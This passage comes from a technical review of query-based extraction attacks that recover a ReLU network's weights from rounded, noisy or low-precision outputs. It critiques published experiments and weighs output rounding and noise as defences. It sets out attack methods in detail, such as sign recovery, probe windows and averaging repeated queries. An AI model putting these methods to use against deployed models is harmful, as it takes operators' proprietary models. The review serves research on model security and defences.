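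For larger networks, Noman and colleagues split the neurons into two halves, find the best-fitting sign combinations for each half and try every pair. With 40 neurons, each half has about a million combinations. The search still grows exponentially, but each additional neuron multiplies the work by √2 instead of 2. This can fail because a fit using half the neurons leaves the other half's contribution unexplained, so the correct combination may not be among the best-fitting ones.

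There is a way to avoid the search. Since σ(z) = (z + |z|)/2, a one-hidden-layer network can be written as

f(x) = Σ u_j|w_j·x + b_j| + a·x + c₀

where u_j = v_j/2 and a = Σ u_j w_j. The absolute values do not change if a row and its bias are reversed. The attacker can therefore insert the extracted rows with arbitrary signs and find u_j, a and c₀ by ordinary least squares.

Let p_j be the extracted row, so that w_j = τ_j p_j with τ_j equal to 1 or −1. (The fit absorbs any difference in scale.) Then

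a = Σ τ_j u_j p_j

This is a linear system with one equation per input and one unknown per neuron. It has a unique solution if the rows are linearly independent and no u_j is zero, which requires the hidden layer to be no wider than the input. In the example, suppose the attacker has (1, 0.5) with bias 0 and (−1, 1) with bias 1, so the second neuron is reversed. The fit gives u = (0.3, −0.2) and a = (0.1, 0.35), and the system becomes

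0.3τ₁ + 0.2τ₂ = 0.1

0.15τ₁ − 0.2τ₂ = 0.35

The solution is τ₁ = 1 and τ₂ = −1, so the second row's sign must be flipped. Only the signs matter, so τ₁ = 0.8 and τ₂ = −1.3 would lead to the same correction.

The method of Carlini and colleagues works under the same condition. They start at a critical point of one neuron and find two inputs at which that neuron's extracted input is 1 and −1 while all the others keep their values. The output does not change on the inactive side. In the example, (1.2, 0.2) is a critical point of the second neuron, where the output is 0.88. With the row (1, −1) and bias −1, the two inputs are about (1.533, −0.467) and (0.867, 0.867), where the outputs are 0.48 and 0.88. The output is unchanged on the negative side, so this orientation is correct, which agrees with the linear system. This test can also work with a rounded oracle, because the other neurons' inputs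 stay fixed and the attacker can lengthen the step until the output changes by many levels.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) finds all the signs in a layer at once by solving a system of equations. For one hidden layer, this amounts to writing a gradient as a combination of the extracted rows, in which only active neurons have nonzero coefficients. The measured gradient (0.602, 0.297) at (0.5, 0.2) is approximately 0.599 · (1, 0.5) + 0.003 · (1, −1). The second coefficient is close to zero, so only the first neuron is active there. The attacker already has this gradient and needs no further queries.

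The one-hidden-layer networks that Noman and colleagues attacked all had more inputs than hidden neurons, so their weight rows were probably linearly independent. If they were, the attack needed neither the exhaustive search nor the split into halves.

### Fitting the last layer

Once the hidden layer has been estimated, the output is linear in the remaining unknowns, v and c. The attack queries new random inputs, calculates the hidden neurons' outputs for each, and finds v and c by least squares. A network with 20 hidden neurons leaves only 21 unknowns, so rounding errors of at most s/2 per answer largely average out over many queries. Errors in the rows and biases do not average out this way, although the fit compensates for some of them. The fit can also give a spurious row an output weight close to zero, but it cannot replace a missing neuron.

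A wrong sign for neuron j changes the function by the affine term v_j(w_j·x + b_j). Noman and colleagues' fit includes a constant but no term in x, so it generally cannot correct this error. The version with absolute values can, so it is a complete copy of the network even before the attacker knows any signs. It can also represent a neuron that stays active throughout the sampled range and so never produces a jump. To turn this copy into an ordinary ReLU network, the attacker can write its linear term a·x as σ(a·x) − σ(−a·x), which adds two neurons.

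### A second hidden layer

Noman and colleagues extend the attack to two hidden layers by recovering the first layer, changing coordinates and repeating the procedure. The jumps of a first-layer neuron are still parallel, but their length depends on which second-layer neurons are active. The jumps of a second-layer neuron change direction as first-layer neurons switch on or off, so directions that repeat mostly belong to the first layer.

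Let r_j be the weight from first-layer neuron j to some second-layer neuron. When the second-layer neuron switches, the gradient jump is a multiple of

Σ r_j w_j, summed over the active first-layer neurons j

The attacker knows the rows w_j and solves for the coefficients r_j. Inactive first-layer neurons do not appear in the sum, so each jump gives only part of the second-layer row, called a partial signature. To complete the row, the attacker combines jumps from places where different first-layer neurons are active. Two partial signatures may belong to the same neuron if their shared entries are in the same proportions. Rounding makes this comparison less reliable, because a tolerance wide enough to accept true matches despite the rounding error also accepts more false ones.

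The coefficients are unique only if the active first-layer rows are linearly independent. Noman and colleagues tried a 10-15-15-1 network, which has 10 inputs, so the active rows are dependent whenever 11 or more first-layer neurons are active. If each neuron were active half the time, independently of the others, this would happen at about 6% of points. The first layer is also wider than the input, so the linear methods for finding its signs do not apply.

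A single least-squares fit cannot test the first layer's signs either, because the rest of the network is not linear. Carlini and colleagues instead collect many critical points of one second-layer neuron and calculate the first layer's outputs at those points for each sign combination. If the signs are right, the outputs all satisfy the same linear equation. Noman and colleagues do not describe how their extension handles this step.

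First-layer errors compound because the attacker uses the extracted rows as coordinates for the second layer. To a first approximation, the relative error in the coefficients can be as large as the sum of the relative errors in the rows and the jump, times the system's condition number, which is large when the active rows are nearly linearly dependent. With a condition number of 10 and errors of 1% in both the rows and the jump, the second-layer weights could be off by 20%. Bias errors add to this by making the attacker misjudge which first-layer neurons are active near a boundary. The attack still produced a usable copy of the 10-15-15-1 network, perhaps because the final fit compensated for part of the error.

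### Deeper networks

Deeper layers bring further problems, even with 64-bit outputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues explain that small changes to the network's input can move a layer's inputs in only a limited number of independent directions. Inactive neurons reduce this number, and no later layer can restore it, so the attacker may have fewer independent equations than unknown weights.

In a network with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, Liu and colleagues found that only about 6% of the fourth layer's critical points gave a unique solution. The original method treated the other points' solutions as unique too, and so produced wrong weights. Liu and colleagues keep the whole set of possible solutions at each point and look for a row common to two sets. They accept a match only if there are more equations than unknowns, since a solution is then very unlikely to arise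 by chance. This made at least 90% of the layer's critical points usable.

They also corrected the belief that critical points from deeper layers never give consistent results. Two such points can give consistent results if the same neurons are active in every layer between the attacked layer and their own. This is rare in wide networks. In the fourth layer of a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, only 3 of 189 groups with more than two points came from the wrong layer.

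With these changes, Liu and colleagues extracted two networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. They recovered more than 99.6% of the weights that could affect the output in the tested range, but most of those weights were in the first layer, which is easy to extract. In the last four hidden layers of the network trained on MNIST, they recovered between 85% and 93%. The copies matched the originals with relative errors below 0.04% on about three quarters of the input space. For a network with 16 neurons per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer, where it recovered only imprecise versions of 12 of the 16 rows. Liu and colleagues name floating-point error as the main remaining obstacle to complete extraction, although their oracle computed and returned its outputs in 64-bit arithmetic.

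## How success depends on the rounding step

Noman and colleagues ran the step-spacing attack at ten precision settings between N = 32 and N = 4. On networks with one hidden layer, it nearly always worked at N = 18 and finer, and nearly always failed at N = 16 and coarser. They attribute the failures to a lack of room for probe windows, but their figures only partly support this.

### Networks and success criterion

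The main test covered two architectures, 20-10-1 and 40-20-1, with three networks of each (random seeds 42, 43 and 44). The group trained them briefly on random data, as in its test of the small-step attack, following the protocol that comes with that attack's code. It counted an extraction as useful if the relative loss on 20,000 new random inputs was below 0.5. Relative loss is the mean absolute difference between the copy's outputs and the true outputs, divided by the mean absolute true output.

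A relative-loss threshold of 0.5 is loose, because a plain linear regression can come close to it without recovering a single weight. A copy that always returns zero has a relative loss of 1. Each ReLU is half a linear function plus half an absolute value, and a regression captures the linear half exactly. For a random network with no biases, perpendicular weight rows and normally distributed inputs, the error on the other half gives a relative loss of about 0.4 to 0.5, depending on how far the average output is from zero. The trained networks may differ, and Noman and colleagues do not report how well a regression would do on them.

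Carlini and colleagues used a far stricter measure, the largest error over a billion random inputs, and their copies had errors of 10^−7 or less. The best copies from the step-spacing attack have a relative loss of about 10^−4 at N = 32. These copies are good for most purposes, but their error is about a million times larger than the rounding error in the oracle's answers at that setting.

### Results for one hidden layer

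| N | 20-10-1 | 40-20-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 24 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 18 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 16 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 14, 12, 10, 8 and 4 | 0 of 3 each | 0 of 3 each |

The attack succeeded in all 18 runs at N = 20 and finer, and failed in all 30 runs at N = 14 and coarser. There is almost certainly a threshold between these settings, but the evidence for its exact position comes from only twelve runs. Five of six succeeded at N = 18, and one of six at N = 16.

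The abstract reports success on every network at N = 18 and finer, but the table shows that the attack failed on one 40-20-1 network at N = 18. The abstract also gives the operator's safe range as N = 18 and coarser, although the attack nearly always worked at N = 18. The discussion section gives N = 16 instead. The group describes losses of about 0.5 or more for all six networks at N = 16 and coarser, but the successful attack at N = 16 must have had a loss below 0.5.

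Three seeds are few for an attack of this kind, because its results depend heavily on the attacker's random choices. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) repeated the small-step attack with different random choices. On the second layer of one network trained on MNIST, three of these runs took over 1,000 seconds each and got 4, 5 and 10 neurons wrong. A fourth took 54 seconds and got every neuron right.

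Foerster and colleagues also found that networks trained on random data were easier to extract than networks trained on a real task. For a second layer with 64 neurons, recovering the weight rows up to sign took 135 seconds on average in a random-data network, but 496 and 4,650 seconds in two MNIST networks. Many neurons in the MNIST networks are rarely active, so the attacker has trouble finding inputs that switch them on or off. These experiments did not use rounded outputs, but a step-spacing attack also has to find such inputs, so it may also do worse on networks trained on a real task.

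### The 80-40-1 network and the number of queries

The group tested one larger network, with 80 inputs, 40 hidden neurons and seed 42:

| N | Relative loss | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.12 | 7.7 million |
| 20 | 0.11 | 9.0 million |
| 18 | 0.35 | 12.2 million |
| 16 | 0.68 | 31.5 million |
| 8 | 0.74 | 47.8 million |
| 4 | no copy | 46.1 million |

The threshold is in the same place as for the smaller networks. The copy at N = 18 counts as a success, but its loss of 0.35 may be only slightly better than a linear regression's. The losses of 0.68 and 0.74 are not signs of partial success, because the attack ends with a least-squares fit that includes a constant, which will usually give a loss below 1 even when the weight rows are useless.

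The loss is no lower at N = 32 than at N = 20, although the rounding step is 4,096 times smaller, so something other than rounding must limit this copy's accuracy. One missing neuron could be enough. If 40 neurons contribute equally and independently to the output, leaving one out causes a relative error of about 1/√40, or 0.16, before the final fit compensates for part of it. The search in two halves may also have chosen wrong signs.

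Even when the attack works, it needs many queries. It took 7.7 million for a network with 3,281 parameters, or about 2,300 per parameter. With unrounded outputs, Carlini and colleagues needed about 90 per parameter for their 80-40-20-1 network.

The high query counts at N = 16 and coarser show that the attack got no further by using more queries in the same way. Noman and colleagues take them as proof that a lack of queries did not cause the failures. But the attack used many of the extra queries to widen windows and replace rejected points, so it might still succeed with the same number if it used them better.

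### Changing the attack's settings

The group varied the attack's settings one at a time on a 20-10-1 network to test whether the threshold in N was an artifact of tuning. These settings included the number of lines, the number of points per line and the threshold for grouping candidates. The loss stayed between 0.02 and 0.30 at N = 18 and never fell below 0.6 at N = 16. They conclude that the barrier near N = 16 is genuine.

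The gap between the two ranges is clear, and these three settings probably did not cause it. However, all three concern how many gradients the attack collects and how it sorts them. They do not include the settings that control how it measures a gradient, which are the target of 64 levels, the fallback of 4 levels and the 10% allowance in the linearity test. These measurement settings, rather than the rounded oracle, may therefore cause the barrier.

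### Do the windows still fit at N = 16?

The group's explanation is that, with rounding at N = 16 and coarser, a window wide enough to span many rounding levels no longer fits inside one linear region, so the linearity test rejects most windows and the remaining slopes are too noisy to group into weight rows.

According to the estimate for random networks, a typical coordinate at N = 16 still has ample room for the window before the nearest boundary, and the group's own figures support this. The relative output error at that setting implies a mean absolute output of about 1.5. Dividing this by the square root of the number of inputs gives slopes of about 0.34 for 20 inputs and 0.24 for 40. With a slope of 0.25, a window spanning 64 rounding levels is about 0.008 wide, while the nearest boundary is on average 0.5 to 0.7 away.

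This calculation uses assumed slopes because Noman and colleagues do not report any, but their failures rule out much smaller ones. The final fit includes a constant, so its typical error cannot be much larger than the standard deviation of the output. A loss of at least 0.6 with a mean output of 1.5 means an average error of at least 0.9, so the standard deviation must be about 0.9 or more. By the Poincaré inequality, a function of normally distributed inputs has a variance no greater than the mean squared length of its gradient. The gradients of the 20-10-1 network must then have a typical length of at least 0.9, or 0.2 per component.

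A typical coordinate understates the difficulty, though, because the attack requires every component of the gradient at a point, and the smallest components require the widest windows. The table below estimates, for random networks, the percentage of points where at least one coordinate has too little room for its window. It assumes normally distributed slopes with a standard deviation of 0.25 and randomly scattered boundaries. The first percentage in each cell is for 20-10-1 networks and the second is for 40-20-1 networks.

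| N | Typical window for 64 levels | Points without room for 64 levels | Points without room for 4 levels | Useful extractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0005 | 5%, 12% | 0.4%, 1% | 6 of 6 |
| 18 | 0.002 | 15%, 35% | 1%, 4% | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | 0.008 | 40%, 74% | 5%, 12% | 1 of 6 |
| 14 | 0.03 | 79%, 98% | 15%, 35% | 0 of 6 |
| 12 | 0.13 | 99%, over 99% | 40%, 74% | 0 of 6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | over 99% for both | 79%, 98% | 0 of 6 |

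The percentages are probably too high because they treat the coordinates as independent. One nearby hyperplane limits many coordinates at once, so the shortages are concentrated in fewer points.

The estimate fits the results well if the attack needs 64 levels for every component, because the share of unusable points then passes one half close to N = 16, where the successes stop. But the attack is supposed to accept as few as 4 levels when it cannot reach 64. With that fallback, most points should remain usable at N = 16 and N = 14, and the successes should not stop before about N = 12.

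Noise in the fallback slopes does not account for this gap. At N = 16, even a window with a half-width of 0.1 gives a gradient component to within 0.00015, which is negligible for a gradient of length about 1. The error becomes noticeable only at points very close to a boundary. The geometric explanation therefore works only if the fallback did not work as intended.

If 64 levels do not fit in the region, the rules for widening and halving a window can easily send the search back and forth between a window that is too narrow and one that crosses a boundary. The search then needs a third rule to stop and keep the best window so far. Noman and colleagues say that the attack falls back in such cases, but not how it decides to do so. If it gave up on some of these points instead, the linearity test would appear to reject most windows, as they report.

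If a shortage of room for 64 levels causes the threshold, lowering the target to 16 levels should move the threshold by two settings, to around N = 14, because the rounding step can then be four times as large. If the threshold does not move, the shortage of room is not the cause.

### Other possible causes

The query counts also suggest how wide the attack's first window was. From N = 32 to N = 20, the rounding step grows by a factor of 4⁶. If the attack had started with windows just wide enough for N = 32, each coordinate would have needed six more enlargements at N = 20, and measuring a gradient would have taken about seven times as many queries. In the 80-40-1 network, the total number of queries rose by only 17%. If the attack measured a similar number of gradients in both runs, its first window must already have spanned 64 levels for most coordinates at N = 20. With slopes of about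 0.17, this requires a half-width of at least 0.0004.

The claimed gradient accuracy of 10^−6 also implies a fairly wide starting window, with a half-width of about 0.001 at a slope of 0.25. With this window, the attack would rarely need to enlarge it at N = 20 or finer rounding. The attack would start to depend on its search for the right width between N = 20 and N = 16, the same range in which it starts to fail. This makes a weakness in the search more likely but does not prove one.

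The effect of stopping at 64 levels on accuracy cannot alone explain the threshold. With a first window of half-width 0.001, a typical slope spans about a million levels at N = 32, about 260 at N = 20 and about 65 at N = 18. At smaller N, the search widens the window to keep the count above 64, so the relative error should be roughly the same at N = 18, 16 and 14. The loss should then level off at N = 18, but it rises sharply at N = 16.

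The 10% allowance in the linearity test is also unlikely to be the problem at N = 16. A kink on one side can cause a slope error of up to about 20% and still pass the test, but a window 0.008 wide rarely contains a kink. The wider windows are used for small components, where a 20% error changes the gradient very little. At N = 12 and coarser, even typical windows are at least 0.1 wide, so the allowance probably makes the gradient estimates significantly worse.

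Noman and colleagues do not give the value of the jump threshold θ, above which the attack keeps a difference between gradients. In the 80-40-1 network, the number of queries rose by a factor of 2.6 as the rounding became coarser, from N = 18 to N = 16, which suggests that the attack had trouble finding enough candidates. If θ had been too low, the attack would have mistaken measurement noise for jumps and reached its target of about 200 candidates early, so the number of queries would have fallen at coarse settings.

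The midpoint errors in the biases do not depend on s, so they cannot produce a threshold in N by themselves, but they could contribute to the loss of 0.12 at N = 32. Given these errors, the best copies' loss of 10^−4 would, by a rough estimate, require sample points only a few thousandths apart, so either the attack samples very densely or the code refines the biases in a way the report does not describe.

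Rejecting points widens the gaps between the remaining sample points, which leads to larger bias errors and more mixed jumps. If an attacker loses 74% of the points on a line, the gaps become almost four times as wide on average. Losing too many points can therefore make the copy inaccurate even when each surviving gradient is accurate. Of the causes considered here, this one fits the results best.

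### The two-hidden-layer network at N = 8

None of this explains the group's one result for two hidden layers. On a 10-15-15-1 network with seed 42, the extended attack achieved a relative loss of 0.117 at N = 32, 0.122 at N = 16 and 0.114 at N = 8. It failed only at N = 4, where it found too few jump candidates. The group calls the result preliminary and leaves it out of the main figures. The success at N = 8 also contradicts their discussion section, where they state that no attack succeeds at that value.

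This network should have been harder to attack than the 20-10-1 network, because it has 30 hidden neurons and only 10 inputs, which puts its boundaries closer together. An estimate like the one above suggests that at N = 8, about 99% of points lack room for even 4 levels in at least one coordinate. If the geometric explanation were complete, the attack would have failed on this network.

The loss is also suspiciously constant. The copy is no worse at N = 8 than at N = 32, even though the rounding step is almost 17 million times as large. If the copy's accuracy depended on measured gradients, we would expect it to change at least somewhat. The final least-squares fit, by contrast, works almost equally well at all three settings because it averages over many queries.

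The loss may depend mainly on the fit and hardly at all on the recovered weights. If this network's outputs varied by only about 12% around their average, a copy that always returned the average would have a relative loss of about 0.12 at every setting. This explanation is also consistent with the result at N = 4, where the attack ran out of candidates before it reached the fit. Networks trained briefly on random binary targets could well have outputs this flat, but the group does not report how much they varied.

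The 20-10-1 network cannot have been this flat, because its failed copies had losses of 0.6 or more even though the fit included a constant. Comparing the extracted copy with the best constant and with a linear regression would settle the question for the 10-15-15-1 network. Without that comparison, the run is weak evidence that the attack works on deeper networks or that rounding at N = 8 fails to protect them.

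### Measurements that would settle the cause

The most useful measurement would record, for each N, the width of each accepted window, the number of levels it spanned, and the reason for every rejection. If most accepted windows at N = 16 span 64 levels and the attack rejects few points, the fault is in the later stages. If the attack rejects many windows that span between 4 and 64 levels, the fallback is not working.

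The record should also include how many accepted windows cross a boundary, which anyone who holds the true weights can check. Abad and colleagues checked this for their own attack by comparing which neurons were active at the start and end of each accepted interval. In 64-bit arithmetic, none of 14,400 accepted intervals crossed a boundary, while about half did in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, only 15% crossed for random weights and 3.5% for trained ones, because a more cautious tolerance stopped the intervals from growing as far.

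A second experiment could test whether inaccurate gradients cause the failure at N = 16. It would replace each measured gradient with the true one, calculated from the weights, and leave the rest of the attack unchanged. If the extraction still fails, the cause must be the missing points, the grouping, the biases or the signs. Supplying true gradients at the rejected points as well would show whether the missing points alone caused the failure. Runs at N = 15, 17 and 19 with more seeds would locate the threshold more precisely.

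Outsiders cannot easily carry out these checks on the original attack. Noman and colleagues mention supplementary code, but their report does not link to it, and there appears to be no public repository. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. Abad and colleagues cite the report and use the same principle of wide windows, but they lower the precision of the whole computation instead of rounding only the output, and they estimate the weights of single neurons without extracting a complete network. The evidence for the threshold between N = 16 and N = 18 therefore comes only from one group's experiments with seven small networks.

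## Random noise, random rounding and low-precision arithmetic

An oracle with a fixed rounding rule always gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating a query doesn't help the attacker. An operator could instead add random noise to the output or round up or down at random, but the attacker can reduce these errors by repeating a query and averaging the answers. The operator could also run the whole network in low-precision arithmetic. The resulting errors are harder to remove because they arise inside the network and usually recur when the attacker repeats a query.

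### Independent noise

Suppose the oracle adds a random error with mean zero and standard deviation ν, and draws a new error for every query. The attacker queries each end of a probe window M times and averages the answers. Each average has variance ν²/M, so their difference has variance 2ν²/M. Dividing the difference by the window's length, 2R, gives a slope estimate with a standard deviation of

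ν / (√2 · R · √M)

For a typical error of ε, the two ends together therefore take

2M = (ν / (Rε))²

queries. In the two-neuron example, with ν = 0.01, R = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, this comes to 400 queries, 200 at each end. Halving the target error quadruples the number, and so does halving the window.

Carlini and colleagues remarked that noise would easily break their attack, which is true for steps of 10^−6. With steps that small, the attack would need about 10^14 queries to measure the example's gradient jump of 0.4 to within 1% at ν = 0.01. Using two windows of half-width 0.5, one on each side of the critical hyperplane, reduces this to about 100 queries.

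Noise still greatly increases the number of queries an attacker needs. The step-spacing attack took 7.7 million queries on the 80-40-1 network at N = 32, and repeating each one 200 times would bring the total to 1.5 billion. Noman and colleagues suggest combining output rounding with rate limits or query auditing. Such limits would be at least as useful alongside noise.

The attacker can also spread the queries evenly over the window and fit a line. This takes three times as many queries for the same accuracy, but the interior points help reveal kinks.

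Adding noise before rounding can help an attacker who averages repeated answers to the same query. Without noise, the answers are identical, so averaging them leaves an error of up to s/2, where s is the rounding step. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s/2, the average converges to within about 0.002s of the true output.

### Rounding up or down at random

Stochastic rounding picks one of the two nearest levels at random, with the closer one more likely. At the example point (0.5, 0.2), the true output is 0.46, which is 3.68 rounding steps of size s = 0.125. The oracle therefore returns level 4 with probability 0.68 and level 3 with probability 0.32. The average answer is 0.68 · 0.5 + 0.32 · 0.375 = 0.46.

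In general, let φ be the fractional part of f/s. The oracle rounds up with probability φ and down with probability 1 − φ, so the mean is exactly f and the variance is s²φ(1 − φ). The variance is largest at φ = ½, where it equals s²/4. Setting ν = s/2 in the formula for independent noise therefore gives an upper limit on the slope's typical error:

s / (2√2 · R · √M)

At s = 0.125 and R = 0.5, reducing the error to 0.001 takes at most 15,625 queries. With fixed rounding, the same window gives a slope of 0.625 instead of 0.6, no matter how many times the attacker repeats the queries.

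Stochastic rounding removes the sharp jumps that the two-jump method needs. Near a point where deterministic rounding would jump, the oracle returns each of the two adjacent levels about half the time, so bisection cannot locate a precise jump. The attacker can still save queries by choosing window ends where the output is close to a whole level, since the variance at φ = 0.01 is 25 times smaller than at φ = ½.

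Honest users pay for this protection. Averaged over all values of φ, the variance is s²/6, twice the mean squared error of ordinary rounding.

Even without repeated queries, a stochastically rounded answer is always off by less than s, so the slope error is less than s/R, twice the limit for fixed rounding. In the worst case, the attacker loses as much accuracy as if N were lowered by one, so the existing step-spacing attack might still work against stochastic rounding at fine settings.

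Noman and colleagues expect stochastic rounding and independent noise to increase the number of queries needed for extraction without making it impossible, which agrees with these calculations. They did not measure the effect of either, and as of October 2026 there seems to be no published test of the step-spacing attack under random output noise.

### Fixed noise and changing rounding steps

An operator can defeat simple repetition by computing the noise from the input with a secret function, so that the same input always gets the same error. But if even a tiny change to the input produces an unrelated error, the attacker can query 200 different points close to each end of the window instead of querying the same point 200 times. In the example, moving up to 0.001 from an end changes the true output by at most 0.0006, and placing the points symmetrically around the end cancels these changes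 in the average.

To prevent this, the operator could give nearby inputs the same error, but the attacker would then use points farther apart. The gradient is the same throughout a linear region, so the attacker can measure the same slope in many parallel windows, each with different errors. A region with many input dimensions has room for many such windows unless the error stays constant over distances comparable to the size of the region.

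Noise that varies slowly over such long distances is less effective than it seems. It acts like a smooth function added to f, so its slope is nearly the same on both sides of a critical hyperplane. The attacker already subtracts the gradients on the two sides to compute the gradient jump, and this cancels most of the noise's slope.

The oracle can also change the rounding step with every query. Noman and colleagues say that this effectively turns rounding into noise injection, but the comparison is only approximate because the errors need not average to zero. Suppose the oracle draws the step uniformly between 0.1 and 0.15 for each query. If the true output is 0.46, the average answer is about 0.452. A fixed step of 0.125 always gives 0.5, so averaging over random steps reduces the error from 0.04 to about 0.008. An output below 0.05 always rounds to zero, so repeating the query reveals nothing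 more about it.

An attacker who knows the range of the rounding step s can do better than averaging. For a true output of 0.46, the largest possible answer occurs when s is just below 0.46/3.5. The output then rounds to level 4, which makes the answer 4/3.5 times the true output, or about 0.526. Multiplying the largest observed answer by 3.5/4 therefore gives a close estimate of 0.46. A changing step can thus reveal more about the output than ordinary noise of the same size.

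### Linearity tests under noise

With fixed rounding, the midpoint test can allow an error of one rounding step and never reject a linear window. Stochastic rounding requires an allowance of two steps for the same guarantee, because each answer can be off by almost a full step. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so no allowance can guarantee that every linear window passes.

If the attacker queries both ends and the midpoint M times each, the residual of a linear window has a standard deviation of

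√1.5 · ν / √M

For ν = 0.01 and M = 200, this is 0.00087. An allowance of three standard deviations wrongly rejects about 0.3% of linear windows. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection per gradient is then about 5% for 20 inputs and 88% for 784. With 784 inputs, the attacker has to raise the allowance to four standard deviations to bring that chance back to 5%.

A larger allowance lets more kinks pass the test. The residual equals R times the slope error, so a kink whose residual equals the three-standard-deviation allowance changes the slope by 0.0026/0.5 = 0.0052. Such a kink passes about half the time, although its slope error is about five times the typical error from noise, which is 0.001. Detecting kinks that change the slope by only 0.001 would take 27 times as many repeats, or 5,400 queries per point.

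### Rounding inside the network

In low-precision arithmetic, the network rounds after every multiplication and addition. *Finite-precision error analysis of cryptanalytic model extraction* (Xu, Zhang and Wang), cited in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), studies how these rounding errors affect extraction.

The rounding step of a floating-point number grows with the number's size. As *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* explains, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 2^−10 (about 0.001) apart between 1 and 2, and 2^−7 (about 0.008) between 8 and 16. When a neuron adds up hundreds of products, small ones can be lost to rounding. For example, adding 0.0004 to a running total of 1.5 leaves it unchanged.

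The network also rounds its input if it stores the input in the same format. In 16-bit arithmetic, inputs of 1.2 and 1.2004 become the same number, so the small-step attack's steps of 10^−5 may not change the input. Errors in a neuron's input also blur the critical hyperplanes, since the neuron can switch slightly too early or too late.

The resulting output error resembles noise that is fixed for each input. Repeating a query usually gives the same error, because the network performs the same calculation, but the error changes irregularly from one input to the next. Averaging over nearby inputs can therefore help. Measuring between two jumps is of little use, because the jumps no longer occur at evenly spaced values of the true output.

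Even in 64-bit arithmetic, the attacker needs steps large enough that the change in output stands out from the arithmetic's rounding errors. Canales-Martínez and colleagues warn that these steps can accidentally switch another neuron on or off.

Noman and colleagues compare rounding at N ≈ 23 to 32-bit precision and conclude that it is not safe. But they rounded only the final output, so their results do not show how well the attack would work on a network that runs entirely in 32-bit arithmetic.

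### Recovering neurons at 64, 32 and 16 bits

Abad and colleagues tested extraction in low-precision arithmetic. They attacked networks with 784 inputs, several outputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. Some networks had random, normally distributed weights, while others were trained on MNIST and reached 92% test accuracy. They simulated 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic in both the network and the attacker's slope calculations.

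The test isolated one part of the attack. Each of six estimators received the same approximate critical point and had to recover the weight row and bias of the neuron that switched there:

- The single-output baseline follows Carlini and colleagues and uses short probes on both sides of the hyperplane.
- A variant of the baseline lengthens the probes as far as its region test allows.
- The first-row estimator measures the gradients of all outputs with short windows but uses only the first output's gradient jump.
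- The pooled estimator uses the same measurements but combines all outputs.
- The pooled estimator with long windows extends each window separately on its two sides.
- The corrected estimator adds a second round of measurements to improve the estimated direction.

The correction uses directions perpendicular to the estimated weight row. If the estimate were perfect, the slopes along these directions would be the same on both sides of the hyperplane, so any difference means the estimate is missing a component. In the two-neuron example, rounding at N = 8 gave a measured jump of (−0.398, 0.406). The slopes perpendicular to this jump, measured exactly, would differ slightly across the hyperplane, and adding the missing component would give a multiple of (−1, 1), the correct direction. Windows in these directions run almost parallel to the hyperplane, so they can be long without crossing it,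 although they may still cross others.

The table shows the median of the largest error in any weight or the bias, after scaling the weight row to length 1. Each cell gives the value for random weights, then the value for trained ones.

| Estimator | 64-bit | 32-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single output, short probes | 1.5 × 10^−10, 1.1 × 10^−10 | 0.0075, 0.0041 | 0.21, 0.22 |
| Single output, long probes | 1.6 × 10^−10, 1.0 × 10^−10 | 0.045, 0.056 | 0.20, 0.26 |
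| First row | 1.9 × 10^−9, 5.0 × 10^−10 | 0.015, 0.0039 | 0.20, 0.26 |
| Pooled, short windows | 4.0 × 10^−10, 1.0 × 10^−10 | 0.0028, 0.00082 | 0.13, 0.22 |
| Pooled, long windows | 4.6 × 10^−15, 3.1 × 10^−15 | 0.040, 0.049 | 0.064, 0.25 |
| Pooled, long windows, corrected | 3.7 × 10^−15, 1.9 × 10^−15 | 0.038, 0.039 | 0.035, 0.30 |

Long windows helped a lot at 64 bits, but at 32 bits they made the pooled estimator 14 times less accurate on random weights and 60 times less accurate on trained weights. No method worked well on trained weights at 16 bits.

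These errors come mostly from the bias. For the pooled estimator with short windows at 32 bits, the median bias error on random weights was 0.0026, compared with an overall error of 0.0028. Abad and colleagues therefore also report an angular error, 1 − |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the estimated and true weight rows. The next table gives this error at 16 bits and the median number of queries on random weights. The query counts for trained weights differ from these by less than 20%.

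| Estimator | Angular error at 16 bits (random, trained) | Queries at 64, 32 and 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Single output, short probes | 0.26, 0.33 | 6,268, 6,208, 5,758 |
| Single output, long probes | 0.86, 0.72 | 18,804, 18,772, 27,290 |
| First row | 0.41, 0.34 | 1,570 at each precision |
| Pooled, short windows | 0.049, 0.38 | 1,570 at each precision |
| Pooled, long windows | 0.024, 0.79 | 55,348, 41,918, 14,588 |
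| Pooled, long windows, corrected | 0.0082, 0.76 | 201,738, 146,110, 52,172 |

An angular error of 0.0082 corresponds to about 7 degrees, 0.38 to about 52 degrees and 0.79 to about 78 degrees. A random guess in 784 dimensions would have an average error of about 0.97, so errors near 0.8 mean that the extraction recovered little of the weight row.

At 64 bits, all six estimators had angular errors below 10^−15. For small angles this measure is half the square of the angle, so even an angle of 4 × 10^−8 radians meets that limit. At 32 bits, the pooled estimator with short windows was the most accurate. On random weights, its angular error was about a third of the single-output baseline's and almost 100 times smaller than that of the variant with long probes. On trained weights, its error was more than 1,000 times smaller than that variant's.

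The 16-bit results also understate the difficulty of extraction. Only 2.4% of the attempted crossings in random networks and 1.1% in trained ones were usable, compared with at least 97% at 32 bits. The medians therefore cover only 44 usable crossings in random networks and 20 in trained ones, and the query counts exclude the search for critical points. For a 16-bit network, finding a clean crossing may be harder than measuring the weight row.

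### What pooling and long windows change

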